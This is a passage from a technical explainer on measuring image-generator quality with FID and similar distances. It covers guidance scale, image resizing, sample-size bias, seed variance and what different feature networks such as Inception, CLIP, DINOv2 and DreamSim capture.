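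When Lee and Kim repeated the sweep on all six reference sets, extra steps moved the generator's average in a similar direction every time. This took it away from the reference on COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K, and towards it on the two face sets. The many smaller directions improved on all six sets. On MJHQ-30K the two effects cancelled, which explains the flat result that density and effective rank could not explain. The position of the reference photographs relative to the generator's drift seems to matter most, and a dataset's density may be only a rough sign of that position.

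The label "simple composition" is less precise than the calculation behind it. The first direction is almost exactly the line between the averages of the two sets (cosine 0.99), but Lee and Kim could interpret it only in terms of their list of 24 concepts. When they measured the composition concept directly, it accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the rise, compared with 24.0% and two thirds for the first direction. With DINOv2 features, composition also dominated the first direction, which accounted for 14.0% of the distance, but the reconstruction was weaker (cosine 0.41).

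### Turning guidance up and down

Guidance combines the model's noise estimates with the prompt (ε_c) and without it (ε_0) as

ε = ε_0 + ω(ε_c − ε_0).

The number ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the second estimate cancels out and there is no guidance. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes.

Lee and colleagues varied ω for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, with 50 steps throughout.

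| Guidance | FID | CMMD | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | −0.286 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | −0.092 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 0.072 |
| 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 0.148 |
| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 0.174 |

FID was best at the weakest guidance, where ImageReward was worst and the sample pictures had degraded details or did not match their prompts. CMMD, which applies MMD to CLIP features, was best at a guidance scale of 3.5, so the choice of score changes which setting looks best. Guidance can affect FID much more than it did here. In *SAGE* (2026), a baseline text-to-image model had an FID of 13.90 without guidance, which rose by 31.5 at a scale of 10.

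*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* reports a similar sweep for MeanFlow on ImageNet. MeanFlow learns to turn noise into an image in one step, but it can also take more. Lowering guidance towards 1 reduced FID at every step count. With 25 steps, guidance of 1 gave an FID of 7.74 and a PickScore of 19.76, while guidance of 7 gave 25.12 and 20.52. The setting with the lowest FID therefore produced images with lower predicted appeal. The paper presents this as a general rule, but its one-step results are an exception. With one step, guidance of 7 gave a worse FID (113.34) and a worse PickScore (18.41) than no guidance (10.00 and 19.49).

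A higher preference score doesn't prove that strong guidance is better, either. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that several preference models give higher scores as guidance rises from 5.5 to 20, even when colours become garish and artefacts appear. One of its tests changed only the colour saturation of 20 real COCO photographs. ImageReward rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did HPS v2. PickScore did not rise steadily with guidance in the paper's sweep, so it is somewhat safer evidence in the MeanFlow case. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best guidance setting probably lies between the two ends of the table, because FID penalises the loss of variety that comes with guidance, while ImageReward ignores variety and partly rewards saturation.

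The guidance scale that gives the lowest FID depends on how the generator works and how many steps it takes, and it isn't always low. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compares models that generate different kinds of target. One that generated the compressed image codes used by Stable Diffusion improved from an FID of 15.98 without guidance to 3.19 with a scale that rose to 6 during generation. One that generated DINOv2 features got its best FID without guidance. In *GuidedBridge* (2026), the best scale was 14 with 40 network evaluations and 9 with 100.

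### Why tuning every model to its best FID is not fair

Since each model has a different best setting, researchers often tune each one's guidance for the lowest FID and compare those scores. This biases the comparison, even though it seems fair.

Part of the bias comes from chance. Suppose that 21 guidance values were equally good, and chance independently moved each measured FID by about 0.05. The lowest of the 21 would be about 0.09 too low, and a rival tested at a single setting would not have this advantage. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) ran a search of this size, testing 21 values from 1.0 to 3.0 for each of three model sizes. The largest model reached its lowest FID, 1.193, at a scale of 2.2, and the middle one reached 1.47 at 2.3. The smallest reached 2.70 at 3.0, the end of the range, so a wider search might have lowered its score further.

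Methods with more settings also get more chances to score well. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) tuned one number for ordinary guidance, but two together for a variant that applies guidance only during part of the generation process. It also tuned separately for FID and FD-DINOv2, so the same model ran with different settings for each score.

The larger problem is that the search tunes the generator's settings to the score. If the lowest FID comes at a guidance scale that nobody would use to make pictures, the comparison does not show how the models perform in practice. Some models also lose more image quality than others to reach their lowest FID, and the FID table does not show how much.

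A shared guidance scale is no more neutral. The one-step benchmark ran its models both ways, with 25 steps for all of them except SiT, which sets its own number:

| Model | FID at guidance 7 | FID at the model's published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| iMF | 6.20 | 5.62 (scale 6) |
| RAE | 11.60 | 2.61 (scale 1.42) |
| SiT | 22.44 | 3.83 (scale 1.5) |
| MeanFlow | 25.12 | 7.74 (scale 1) |

iMF is well ahead of RAE and SiT at a guidance scale of 7, but behind both at the published scales. A scale of 7 favours iMF because it happens to be close to the setting iMF's developers chose and far from the other developers' settings.

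The benchmark's proposed variants of FID divide it by the square of the CLIP score or PickScore to penalize poor alignment or low appeal. This changes little because those scores vary within a narrow range. For MeanFlow with 25 steps, the PickScore variant is 198 without guidance and 597 at guidance 7, so it selects the same setting as plain FID.

*Guidance Matters* has a more useful idea: check whether a new sampling method has the same effect as stronger guidance. The paper splits the method's output at each step into a part that points in the guidance direction and a part at right angles to it. The size of the first part gives an effective guidance scale, and the paper compares the method with ordinary guidance at that scale. As a demonstration, it introduces a method that beat ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 in 62% of HPS v2 comparisons. The method's effective scale was about 8.3,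 and it won only 48% of comparisons against ordinary guidance at that scale.

Preference models and FID can err in opposite directions here. On COCO, the Z-Sampling method raised Stable Diffusion XL's HPS v2 score from 28.73 to 29.56 but worsened its FID from 13.56 to 17.32, so whether the method appears to help depends on which metric is used.

The most informative comparison is therefore a curve for each model, with FID on one axis and a preference or text-match score on the other, using the same number of guidance values for every model. If one model's curve is better throughout, the choice of guidance doesn't matter. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much variety the user will give up. If a paper has room for only one number, the evaluator can choose the guidance with one batch of images and report the FID of a fresh batch. The reported FID then doesn't benefit from chance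 in the first batch, but the choice still favors settings that suit FID. The paper should then state the reference set, the number of steps, the guidance scale and how the evaluator chose it.

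## Preparing the images and deciding how many to use

Two evaluators can use the same generator, guidance scale and reference set and still report different scores. One cause is the software that resizes and saves the images before the feature network processes them. Another is the number of images, because a small set gives a poor estimate of the mean and covariance of the features.

### Shrinking images without inventing patterns

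Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluators have to resize almost all images before using it. Shrinking is riskier than enlarging because it discards information. The crudest method keeps one pixel in every few and drops the rest, which turns fine patterns into coarse ones that were not in the original image, an effect called aliasing.

Good software prevents this by making each new pixel a weighted average of the old pixels it replaces, so the average covers more pixels the more the image shrinks. Some software instead reads at most two neighbouring pixels along each axis, however much it shrinks the image.

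A fixed-width bilinear filter shrinks the striped row 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 to two pixels by averaging the middle two pixels of each group of four. The result is 1 1, which is plain white. If the stripes move two pixels sideways, the row becomes 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 and the filter returns 0 0, which is plain black. A filter stretched to cover the whole area returns 0.5 0.5 both times (if the stripes continue past the edges), which is the grey a viewer would see from a distance.

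In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) measured how much the resizing method matters. They shrank the face photographs in FFHQ from 1,024 pixels to 299 with several methods, and compared each result with the same photographs shrunk by the bicubic filter in PIL, a common Python image library. They then shrank faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN, with the same methods, and again used the bicubic photographs as the reference set.

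| Resizing method | FID of the same photographs | FID of StyleGAN2's images |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Keep the nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 |

The first column should be 0 throughout, because the photographs are the same. The two PIL filters widen as the shrinking gets stronger, while the TensorFlow and PyTorch functions do not. That difference matters far more than the choice between bicubic and bilinear. Shrinking real photographs with the PyTorch function moved them further from the reference than StyleGAN2's fake faces were. An evaluator can easily produce the mismatch in the second column by accident, by downloading ready-made statistics for the reference set and resizing the generated images with different software.

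Using the same faulty resizing method on both sets avoids the mismatch, but it also makes generators look better. With PyTorch's resizing on both sides, StyleGAN2's FID fell from 2.98 to 2.75 on FFHQ and from 65.32 to 57.46 on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art. Parmar and colleagues think aliasing destroys detail that would otherwise help distinguish the two sets. They also found that the resizing function can change which generator scores best when they compared versions of StyleGAN2 trained on 2,000 faces.

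The same problem can arise earlier, when developers shrink their training images. StyleGAN2 networks averaged an FID of 5.13 when trained on faces that PyTorch had shrunk to 256 pixels, and 6.21 when trained on faces shrunk with the bicubic filter. The researchers suspect that the properly shrunk bicubic faces keep more detail and are harder to imitate.

### Rounding, compression and what to report

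A generator outputs decimal pixel values, and saving the image usually rounds them to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Parmar and colleagues found that this rounding changes FID by less than 0.01.

At 256 pixels, FFHQ photographs saved at PIL's default JPEG quality of 75 had an FID of about 21 against the same photographs saved without loss, although the two versions look almost identical. For comparison, StyleGAN2 scored around 3 on these faces. Compression affects FID more when the images are small, because its artifacts remain after the later resizing.

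Compression can even improve a score. The church photographs in LSUN, a large collection of scenes, were already JPEGs of quality 75 when StyleGAN2 was trained on them. The churches it generated had an FID of 4.00 when saved losslessly and 3.48, or 13% lower, when saved as JPEGs of quality 87. The generator had only partly learned to reproduce JPEG artifacts, and compressing its output added the rest.

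In the software versions that Parmar and colleagues tested, PIL's resizing function widened its filter automatically. OpenCV and PyTorch's *F.interpolate* did not, and TensorFlow did so only if the user turned on an option. The FID packages for PyTorch and TensorFlow used these fixed-width functions. The researchers released clean-fid, a package that uses PIL's bicubic filter and includes statistics for common reference sets.

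Default settings change between software versions, so it is safer to test the whole pipeline. An evaluator can prepare some of the reference images twice, once exactly as they save and resize the generated images and once as they normally prepare the reference set, then compute the score between the two sets. The score should be 0, and anything above that comes from the processing.

The report should name the package and its version, the resizing filter, the original resolution and file format of both sets, and the exact feature network. "DINOv2" alone is too vague, because the network comes in several sizes, with or without registers, which are extra inputs that reduce extreme values in its feature maps. *GPIC* (2026) found that the small, base and large versions consistently gave lower FD-DINOv2 scores with registers than without, while the giant version gave similar scores either way.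 The paper uses the large version without registers, following earlier work.

### Why small sets score too high

A perfect generator produces images with exactly the same distribution as real ones. Its true Fréchet distance is 0, but any finite set of its images will score above 0.

The mean is the easier part to analyse. With N images, the average of each feature misses its true value by a random amount, and the mean square of that miss is the feature's variance divided by N. The Fréchet formula squares the misses, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. Added up over all the features, they raise the score on average by

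Tr(Σ_g) / N.

The covariance matrix has many more entries to estimate than the mean. With d independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and N images, each of the d² entries has a mean squared error of about 1/N (2/N on the diagonal). For small errors, the trace term of the formula is about a quarter of the sum of these squared errors, or d(d + 1)/(4N). With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the mean adds only 0.04 to the score, while the covariance adds about 21.

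Real Inception features are less spread out than those in this example, so the bias is smaller, but it follows the same pattern. In the CIFAR-10 test in *What FID Hides*, using 12.5 times as many real photographs cut their score to about a twelfth, as expected if the bias is proportional to 1/N.

Sets with fewer images than features do worse still, because their covariance matrix has no spread in many directions. In the example with unit variances, each such direction adds 1 to the distance, so a perfect generator would score above 1,000 with 1,000 images. With slightly more images than features, the matrix has some spread in every direction, but the estimate is still too large in some directions and too small in others. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) compared a diffusion model's images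 with ImageNet photographs, and FID needed more than 2,000 samples to separate the two clearly. Ranking two good generators takes far more samples than that.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for N images with d-dimensional features, the worst-case bias is proportional to d²/N when the features are Gaussian and the reference distribution is known exactly. Under the same conditions, random scatter adds an error of only about √(d/N) when N is large. Most of the error in a typical FID is therefore systematic, and repeating the measurement will not reveal it. Averaging ten scores from 5,000 images each leaves the bias of a 5,000-image score, whereas pooling all 50,000 images into one set cuts the bias to about a tenth.

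By this theory, networks with fewer features need fewer images. The large DINOv2 network has 1,024 features and the large CLIP network has 768, so if their features were equally spread, they would need about a quarter and a seventh as many images as Inception, respectively. But real features are not equally spread, and when Chen and colleagues tested all three networks on ImageNet generators, the ordinary estimate was still noticeably too high in some settings, even with 300,000 images.

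### When the bias changes the ranking

If the bias were the same for every generator, it would not affect rankings. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it is not. The expected score with N images is approximately

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N,

where FID_∞ is the score with unlimited images and K depends on the generator. The term for the mean, Tr(Σ_g)/N, suggests why K differs. Widely spread features make the estimates noisier, so a generator with more variety tends to have a larger K, and small sets make it look worse than it is.

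Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of the same design and plotted their FID against 1/N, where N is the number of images. One GAN scored better at one N, the two were about level at another, and the second scored better at a third. They conclude that no comparison at a fixed N is reliable. That is too strong for generators with very different scores, since a difference in bias will not erase a gap of 20 points. But when scores are close, using the same N for both generators does not guarantee the right order. Chen and colleagues cite a constructed example with 2,048 Gaussian features in which scores from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order.

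For example, generator A might have a true score of 4.0 and K = 60,000, while generator B has a true score of 4.3 and K = 40,000.

| Number of images | A | B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 8.3 | B |
| 25,000 | 6.4 | 5.9 | B |
| 50,000 | 5.2 | 5.1 | B |
| 100,000 | 4.6 | 4.7 | A |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 4.3 | A |

The lines cross at about 67,000 images, so the usual 50,000 gives the wrong winner.

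Chong and Forsyth's remedy uses the fact that the points lie almost on a straight line when FID is plotted against 1/N:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their features once.
2. Choose 15 set sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, shuffle the features, take that many, and compute the FID against the full reference set.
4. Fit a straight line to FID as a function of 1/N.
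5. Read off the line's value at 1/N = 0. This is the estimate of FID_∞.

Two sample sizes are enough to illustrate the method. In the example, A scores 6.4 with 25,000 images and 5.2 with 50,000. Doubling the number of images halves the bias, so the drop of 1.2 equals the remaining bias, and the estimate is 5.2 − 1.2 = 4.0. For B, the drop is 0.8 and the estimate is 5.1 − 0.8 = 4.3. Both estimates match the true scores, and A has the better score.

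Nobody knows a real generator's FID_∞, so Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the score that 100,000 images would give. The predictions were close to the measured scores for all the GANs they tried. Evenly spaced values of N worked better than evenly spaced values of 1/N, which put most of the points at small sizes, where the scores are noisier.

Extrapolation magnifies chance errors. The two-point version doubles the larger set's score and subtracts the smaller set's. If the two sets are separate and each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The straight line also ignores smaller terms such as 1/N², which Chen and colleagues prove can grow with the cube of the number of features. They propose two improvements. The first also fits these terms and gives less weight to noisier points. The second estimates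 the error terms directly from separate batches of images. With Inception features, the first was about as accurate with 10,000 images as Chong and Forsyth's method was with 50,000, and the second had the lowest average error at 50,000. One of the two was also the most accurate at 50,000 images for DINOv2 and CLIP.

None of this corrects for a small reference set. If the reference is the full training set and the aim is to match that set, its mean and covariance are exact. If it is a sample meant to represent a wider population, such as the 25,252 web images in the one-step benchmark, it adds its own error. *HistoFID* (2026), which scores generated microscope images of tissue, handles this by comparing each score with a baseline that uses the same number of images. This removes the bias shared by the score and the baseline, but not the bias that depends on the generator. KID avoids the problem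 because MMD has an unbiased estimate, and Berthet and colleagues claim that 5,000 images are enough for their sliced distance.

### Telling a real difference from luck

Even with the bias removed, a score changes with each new sample of images. Chong and Forsyth scored each of five GANs 50 times, using 50,000 images each time, and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06, or 0.4% to 1% of the score. Starting the generators from an evenly spaced sequence of numbers instead of ordinary random ones reduced this variation, in one case from 0.058 to 0.044.

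Retraining a model with a different random seed changes its FID much more than drawing new images from the same trained model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of a mid-sized SiT model on ImageNet with the same recipe and different seeds, then scored each copy ten times without guidance. The average FID was 34.74. The averages of the 25 copies had a standard deviation of 0.44, about three times the 0.14 from drawing new images from one copy. Individual scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

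They also varied the sources of randomness one at a time. The noise that training adds at every step caused the most variation (a standard deviation of 0.34), followed by the network's initial weights (0.29) and the order of the training images (0.22). With all three fixed, small numerical differences between runs on several processors still moved the final weights by 5 to 6%, but FID hardly changed (0.05).

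Someone choosing between two finished networks only needs to draw new images from each a few times, but someone claiming that a new training method is better has to train each method several times, because either result could come from a lucky run. Scoring one network with ten batches of images reduces the sampling noise by a factor of about three but leaves the variation between training runs unchanged. Among the largest SiT models, the best run reached the worst run's final FID in little more than half as many training steps.

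Across four model sizes and a wide range of training lengths, the standard deviation between copies stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of FID, with a median of 1.3%. Dufour and colleagues turn this into a 95% margin for the average of k trained copies:

± 0.0254 × FID / √k.

For an FID of 15, the margin is ±0.38 with one copy and ±0.17 with five. By this formula, about 15 copies are enough to bring the margin below ±0.1, the size of many published improvements, although the paper recommends 25.

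The paper gives thresholds for a meaningful gap that range from 1.3% to between 3 and 4%. The highest is right for comparing two single runs because both scores vary, which makes the margin for their difference √2 times the margin for one score, or about 3.6% of FID. An improvement from 15.0 to 14.7 is only 2%, so one run of each method cannot establish it.

Guidance reduces the variation between copies. When Dufour and colleagues chose the guidance scale with the lowest FID for each copy and batch, the average FID fell to 7.42 and the standard deviation to 0.67%, which lowers the threshold for comparing two single runs to about 1.9%. But tuning also changed which copies were best, and 8 of the 25 moved by at least five places. A developer who picks a network by its unguided score may pick the wrong one to use with guidance.

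FD-DINOv2 scores also vary with chance differences in training. On the same 25 copies, FD-DINOv2 averaged 709, with a standard deviation of 6.1 between copies and 1.3 between batches from the same copy. The relative variation between copies was somewhat smaller than for FID (0.86% against 1.26%), and both scores put the copies in almost the same order.

These percentages come from one family of models on one dataset, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere. In Chong and Forsyth's test, drawing new images alone moved StyleGAN's score by about 1%, more than twice as much as for SiT. Measuring the variation directly is better when retraining is practical. Suppose two methods have average scores of 7.42 and 7.30, and the scores of retrained copies of each have a standard deviation of 0.05. With one copy of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √2, or 0.07, so the gap of 0.12 is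 only 1.7 standard errors and could well be due to chance. With five copies of each, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the same gap is almost four standard errors. Few developers of large text-to-image models can afford to train five copies, so their scores are evidence about one network and only weak evidence about the method that produced it.

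## What Inception, CLIP, DINOv2 and DreamSim features respond to

A flaw that doesn't change an image's features cannot affect the score, and a network's training largely determines which flaws those are. A classifier that has to separate dozens of dog breeds must encode fur and ears in detail, but if no class depends on eyes, it can give a face with a melted eye almost the same features as any other face.

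| Network | Training task | Training images | Features per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Choose one of 1,000 class labels | 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs | 2,048 |
| CLIP (large) | Match each image to its caption | 400 million captioned web images | 768 |
| DINOv2 (large) | Give matching outputs for different views of the same image | 142 million images, without labels | 1,024 |
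| DreamSim | Agree with people about which of two images is closer to a third | 15,941 triplets of generated images, added to the data behind three older networks | 1,792 |

### Inception and the ImageNet classes

The last convolutional layer of Inception-v3 produces 2,048 maps, each an 8 by 8 grid of numbers. The network averages each grid into one feature, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. FID uses these features, which are only one linear step from the class scores. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on both the features and the class scores for many snapshots of a generator in training, and the two distances were almost perfectly correlated (*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, 2022).

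Inception's features are close to a list of evidence for and against each ImageNet class. They are also biased towards texture, since earlier research found that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape.

FID applies only to sets of images, so finding out which parts of a single picture affect it takes some ingenuity. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did it like this:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the features of 50,000 real images and 49,999 generated ones.
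2. Add the picture of interest as the 50,000th generated image and update the generated mean and covariance.
3. For each of the 2,048 maps, work out how fast FID changes as each of the 64 cells changes. Square these rates and average them to get the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps, and stretch the resulting 8 by 8 grid over the picture as a heatmap.

For faces generated by StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, heatmaps showed that the areas that affected FID most were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so the Inception classifier gives a portrait whichever label fits best, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". The heatmaps highlighted the place where that object would be, even though FID does not use the labels. In the average heatmap of 50,000 generated faces, the face was still less important than its surroundings.

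The heatmaps were better for cats, because ImageNet has several classes of cat. They mostly covered the animal, along with some background objects such as washbasins. To check the method, the researchers added noise to either the more important or the less important half of each face picture's pixels. Noise in the more important half raised FID more.

### Lowering FID without changing a single image

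If FID depends heavily on ImageNet labels, a generator's score should improve when its images receive the same mix of labels as the real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by choosing among images that StyleGAN2 had already made. They counted how many of 50,000 real faces received each top label, then kept generated faces to match those counts. If 800 real faces were labeled "bow tie", the chosen set also had 800 "bow tie" faces.

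FID on the faces fell from 5.30 to 4.70. Across five datasets (faces, cats, cars, places and dogs), it fell by 8 to 11%.

A second experiment matched all the features instead of only the top label. The researchers generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimize the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 faces at random, using the weights as probabilities. This reduced FID by two thirds, to 1.78. On the other datasets, FID fell by between 42% and 72%.

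If the image sets chosen with Inception were really better, the Fréchet distance should also improve when computed with other feature networks. The table gives the change in this distance on faces when the researchers kept the same images but swapped the network.

| Feature network | What it learned from | Change after matching top labels | Change after matching all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs and labels | −11.3% | −66.4% |
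| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs and labels | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | ImageNet photographs, no labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Web images and captions | −0.7% | −4.3% |

Much of the improvement also appears with ResNet-50 features, because ResNet-50 learned the same labels. It hardly appears with CLIP features, and the researchers hardly noticed it when they looked at random samples from the chosen sets. The 10% of faces with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest contained realistic and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions. KID fell by 87.5%, even more than FID, so replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance on the same features does not solve the problem.

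The researchers also tried matching only the few most likely labels for each image. FID dropped quickly as they included more of these labels, and a small number of labels produced most of the possible drop. Labels from the middle of the classifier's ranking had much less effect.

Correcting the number of bow ties can count as a genuine improvement, since a generator is supposed to match the whole distribution of real pictures, and the 4.3% fall in the CLIP distance may reflect a small real gain. But a small gain does not explain why FID fell by two thirds. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call this difference the "perceptual null space" of FID, meaning changes in the score that have no visible counterpart in the images.

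Nobody openly publishes results from images selected like this, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. The paper's practical example is Projected FastGAN, a GAN in which the network that judges the images during training builds on a classifier already trained on ImageNet. Its FID on faces was similar to StyleGAN2's, but its faces were visibly more distorted, and people had also preferred StyleGAN2 in a study by the method's developers. StyleGAN2 had a much better FD-CLIP.

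Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the pretrained classifier leaked ImageNet features into the generator, which then reproduced them unusually well. This is plausible, but the two GANs also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the leak.

The paper does not recommend abandoning FID, because large values indicate failed training quite reliably and FID works well for following a single training run. The researchers also report that when small changes to one system improve its FID, the images usually get better too, but their evidence is conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 models. FID is most likely to mislead when two very different systems have similar scores, or when one of them used an ImageNet classifier in training. In those cases the researchers advise computing a second Fréchet distance with a network that was not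 trained on ImageNet.

PyTorch and TensorFlow supply versions of Inception-v3 with different weights, and the choice changes the FID. The same StyleGAN2 faces scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow weights and 3.69 with the PyTorch weights, and the same generated cats scored 8.25 and 6.64. Published scores normally use the TensorFlow weights, so a paper that uses the PyTorch weights by mistake can appear to beat its rivals by more than a point.

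### CLIP: features that predict captions

CLIP's image network is trained jointly with a text network on large batches of pictures and captions. Training raises the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and the vector of its own caption, and lowers the picture's similarity to the other captions in the batch.

CLIP is trained to match each picture to its own caption among many, so a picture's features have to capture whatever distinguishes its caption from the others. Captions cover far more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They mention people, clothes, places, moods, artistic styles and events, none of which an ImageNet classifier needs to encode as such. But they rarely mention the grain of a wooden table or the number of fingers on a hand, so training does little to make CLIP encode such details accurately.

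CLIP also comes in many versions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used the small ViT-B/32, which cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 square patches. Later work often uses ViT-L/14, which is larger and cuts the same image into 256. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that the smaller versions agreed less closely with human judgements of realism. Reports of an FD-CLIP score should state the model's training data as well as its size, because independent groups have trained the same design on different collections of web images.

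### DINOv2: features that survive cropping

DINOv2 is trained by self-distillation, without labels or captions. Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same picture, some with altered colours. The student learns to predict the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also learns to predict the teacher's features for patches of the picture that are hidden from the student.

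DINOv2 features must capture what different crops of an image have in common, such as the objects, their parts and the type of scene. Hiding patches during training also encourages the features to encode local detail. Because training rewards the student for ignoring differences between crops, the features may be fairly insensitive to a shift in colour or framing. A slight orange tint in every generated picture might therefore raise a DINOv2-based distance less than garbled objects would.

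DINOv2's 142 million training images come from standard research datasets and the web. They include ImageNet's photographs, so the network is not independent of ImageNet. But DINOv2 was trained without the labels, so its training does not depend on ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes.

A larger DINOv2 network takes longer to run. When Stein and colleagues computed features for 50,000 images on one graphics card, the base version took about 4 minutes, the large one 15 and the giant one 85. They suggest using the base version to follow training and the large one for the final score, because the two gave similar results.

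### Comparing heatmaps across networks

Stein and colleagues applied the heatmap method to eight feature networks, using images from ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN-Bedroom. They had to adapt it somewhat for networks like CLIP and DINOv2, which work on patches instead of convolutional maps.

Inception's heatmaps again lay outside the faces. In bedrooms they covered a single object, and even on ImageNet photographs they did not cover the whole image. ConvNeXt, a much newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, produced similar heatmaps, so Inception's age and short list of classes do not fully explain the pattern.

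CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on the main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a portrait or the bed in a bedroom. Stein and colleagues presume that this comes from CLIP's training captions, which name objects and leave out fine detail. DINOv2's heatmaps usually covered the structure of the whole image but also picked out the important objects. The heatmaps of MAE and data2vec, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, spread widely over textures and shapes, often with less weight on the main object.

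Stein and colleagues conclude, partly from judgement by eye, that DINOv2 offers the best balance between objects and overall structure. Their main figure shows only two pictures from each dataset, with more in the appendix. The sign of a heatmap has no fixed meaning, and they reversed the colours for CLIP, DINOv2 and two other networks because this seemed to fit the pictures better. A heatmap can show that a region affects the distance without showing whether an error there would increase it.

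The first of two numerical tests used the human choices between distorted patches from Zhang and colleagues' LPIPS study. MAE and data2vec agreed with people most often. SimCLRv2 agreed least, probably because it was trained to give the same features to heavily altered copies of a picture, which teaches it to disregard distortions.

The second test measured how varied each network's features were within each ImageNet class, then compared which classes came out as more varied. MAE and data2vec gave results similar to each other and to a measurement on raw pixels. The results for CLIP, DINOv2, SwAV and ConvNeXt were closer to Inception's. Among the patch-based networks, CLIP's results were the closest to Inception's and the furthest from the pixel measurement. So CLIP and DINOv2, like Inception, mainly encode what is in a picture, and very fine texture may have little effect on their distances.

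SwAV is a self-supervised network that learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, by grouping similar pictures and requiring different views of a picture to fall into the same group. Its heatmaps overlapped with those of the classifiers more than any other self-supervised network's did, but in the experiment by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues its distance fell only slightly when they matched the labels. Two networks can therefore have similar heatmaps and still give different scores. SwAV may respond to the same objects as Inception but encode them differently.

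### Which changes to a face register

In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024) tested which facial attributes a distance is sensitive to. They started with 1,427 generated faces that all had light skin, short hair and a neutral expression, without hats, glasses or make-up. For each of eight attributes, such as a hat, long hair, darker skin, wrinkles or a frown, they made a copy of every face with only that attribute changed.

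They then built pairs of image sets that differed only in how common an attribute was. If 20% of the faces in one set wore hats and 70% in the other, the gap was 50 percentage points. They computed the Fréchet distance for gaps from 0 to 100 points, using ten random draws of 1,000 face pairs for each gap. Raw distances have different scales for different networks, so it is more informative to compare attributes within one network.

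With Inception features, hats had the largest effect, as the earlier heatmaps suggested. Wrinkled or smooth skin, a chubbier face and a frown had very little effect. SwAV, which was trained without ImageNet's labels, gave much the same pattern, so the training photographs alone seem to be enough to produce the emphasis on hats.

In another test, Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred one region in real FFHQ photographs and divided the distance this produced by the distance for fully blurred photographs. Blurring the eyes barely changed the distance with Inception or SwAV features, and SwAV was also insensitive to a blurred nose or mouth. A generator that consistently made bad eyes could therefore have an excellent FID. CLIP features responded to every attribute and every blurred region, however small.

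The three face-trained networks tested also had gaps. A network that classifies race, age and gender was very sensitive to hair length, probably because hair length correlates with perceived gender, but insensitive to blurred eyes, noses and mouths. A version of SwAV trained on FFHQ was also insensitive to those blurs. A face-recognition network detected them but responded much less to hair, as expected, since such networks are trained to match photographs of the same person across different hairstyles.

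These results call for caution, partly because the edited faces came from generators, which cannot change one attribute without slightly affecting others. Some of the edits used StyleCLIP, which steers changes with CLIP itself, so the attribute test may favour CLIP. CLIP also did well on the blur test, which does not have this problem. Each set contained only 1,000 faces, which makes the distances too high, but this should affect the level of the curves more than their shape. The six networks did not include DINOv2 or DreamSim, so the study does not show whether they would respond to a blurred eye.

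### DreamSim: learning from human choices

DreamSim fine-tunes three existing networks to match human judgements of image similarity. Fu and colleagues wanted those judgements to cover differences in things like pose, which patch-based distances often miss and comparisons between whole categories are too coarse to show.

The DreamSim researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to create 100,000 triplets of images, each from a single prompt of the form "An image of a" followed by a category. One image was the reference, and online workers chose which of the other two was more similar to it. In each of ten rounds, the researchers kept only the triplets on which everyone had agreed so far. They also discarded all answers from the roughly one-fifth of workers who failed a test question in which one of the choices was the reference image itself. This left 20,019 triplets with about seven unanimous votes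 each.

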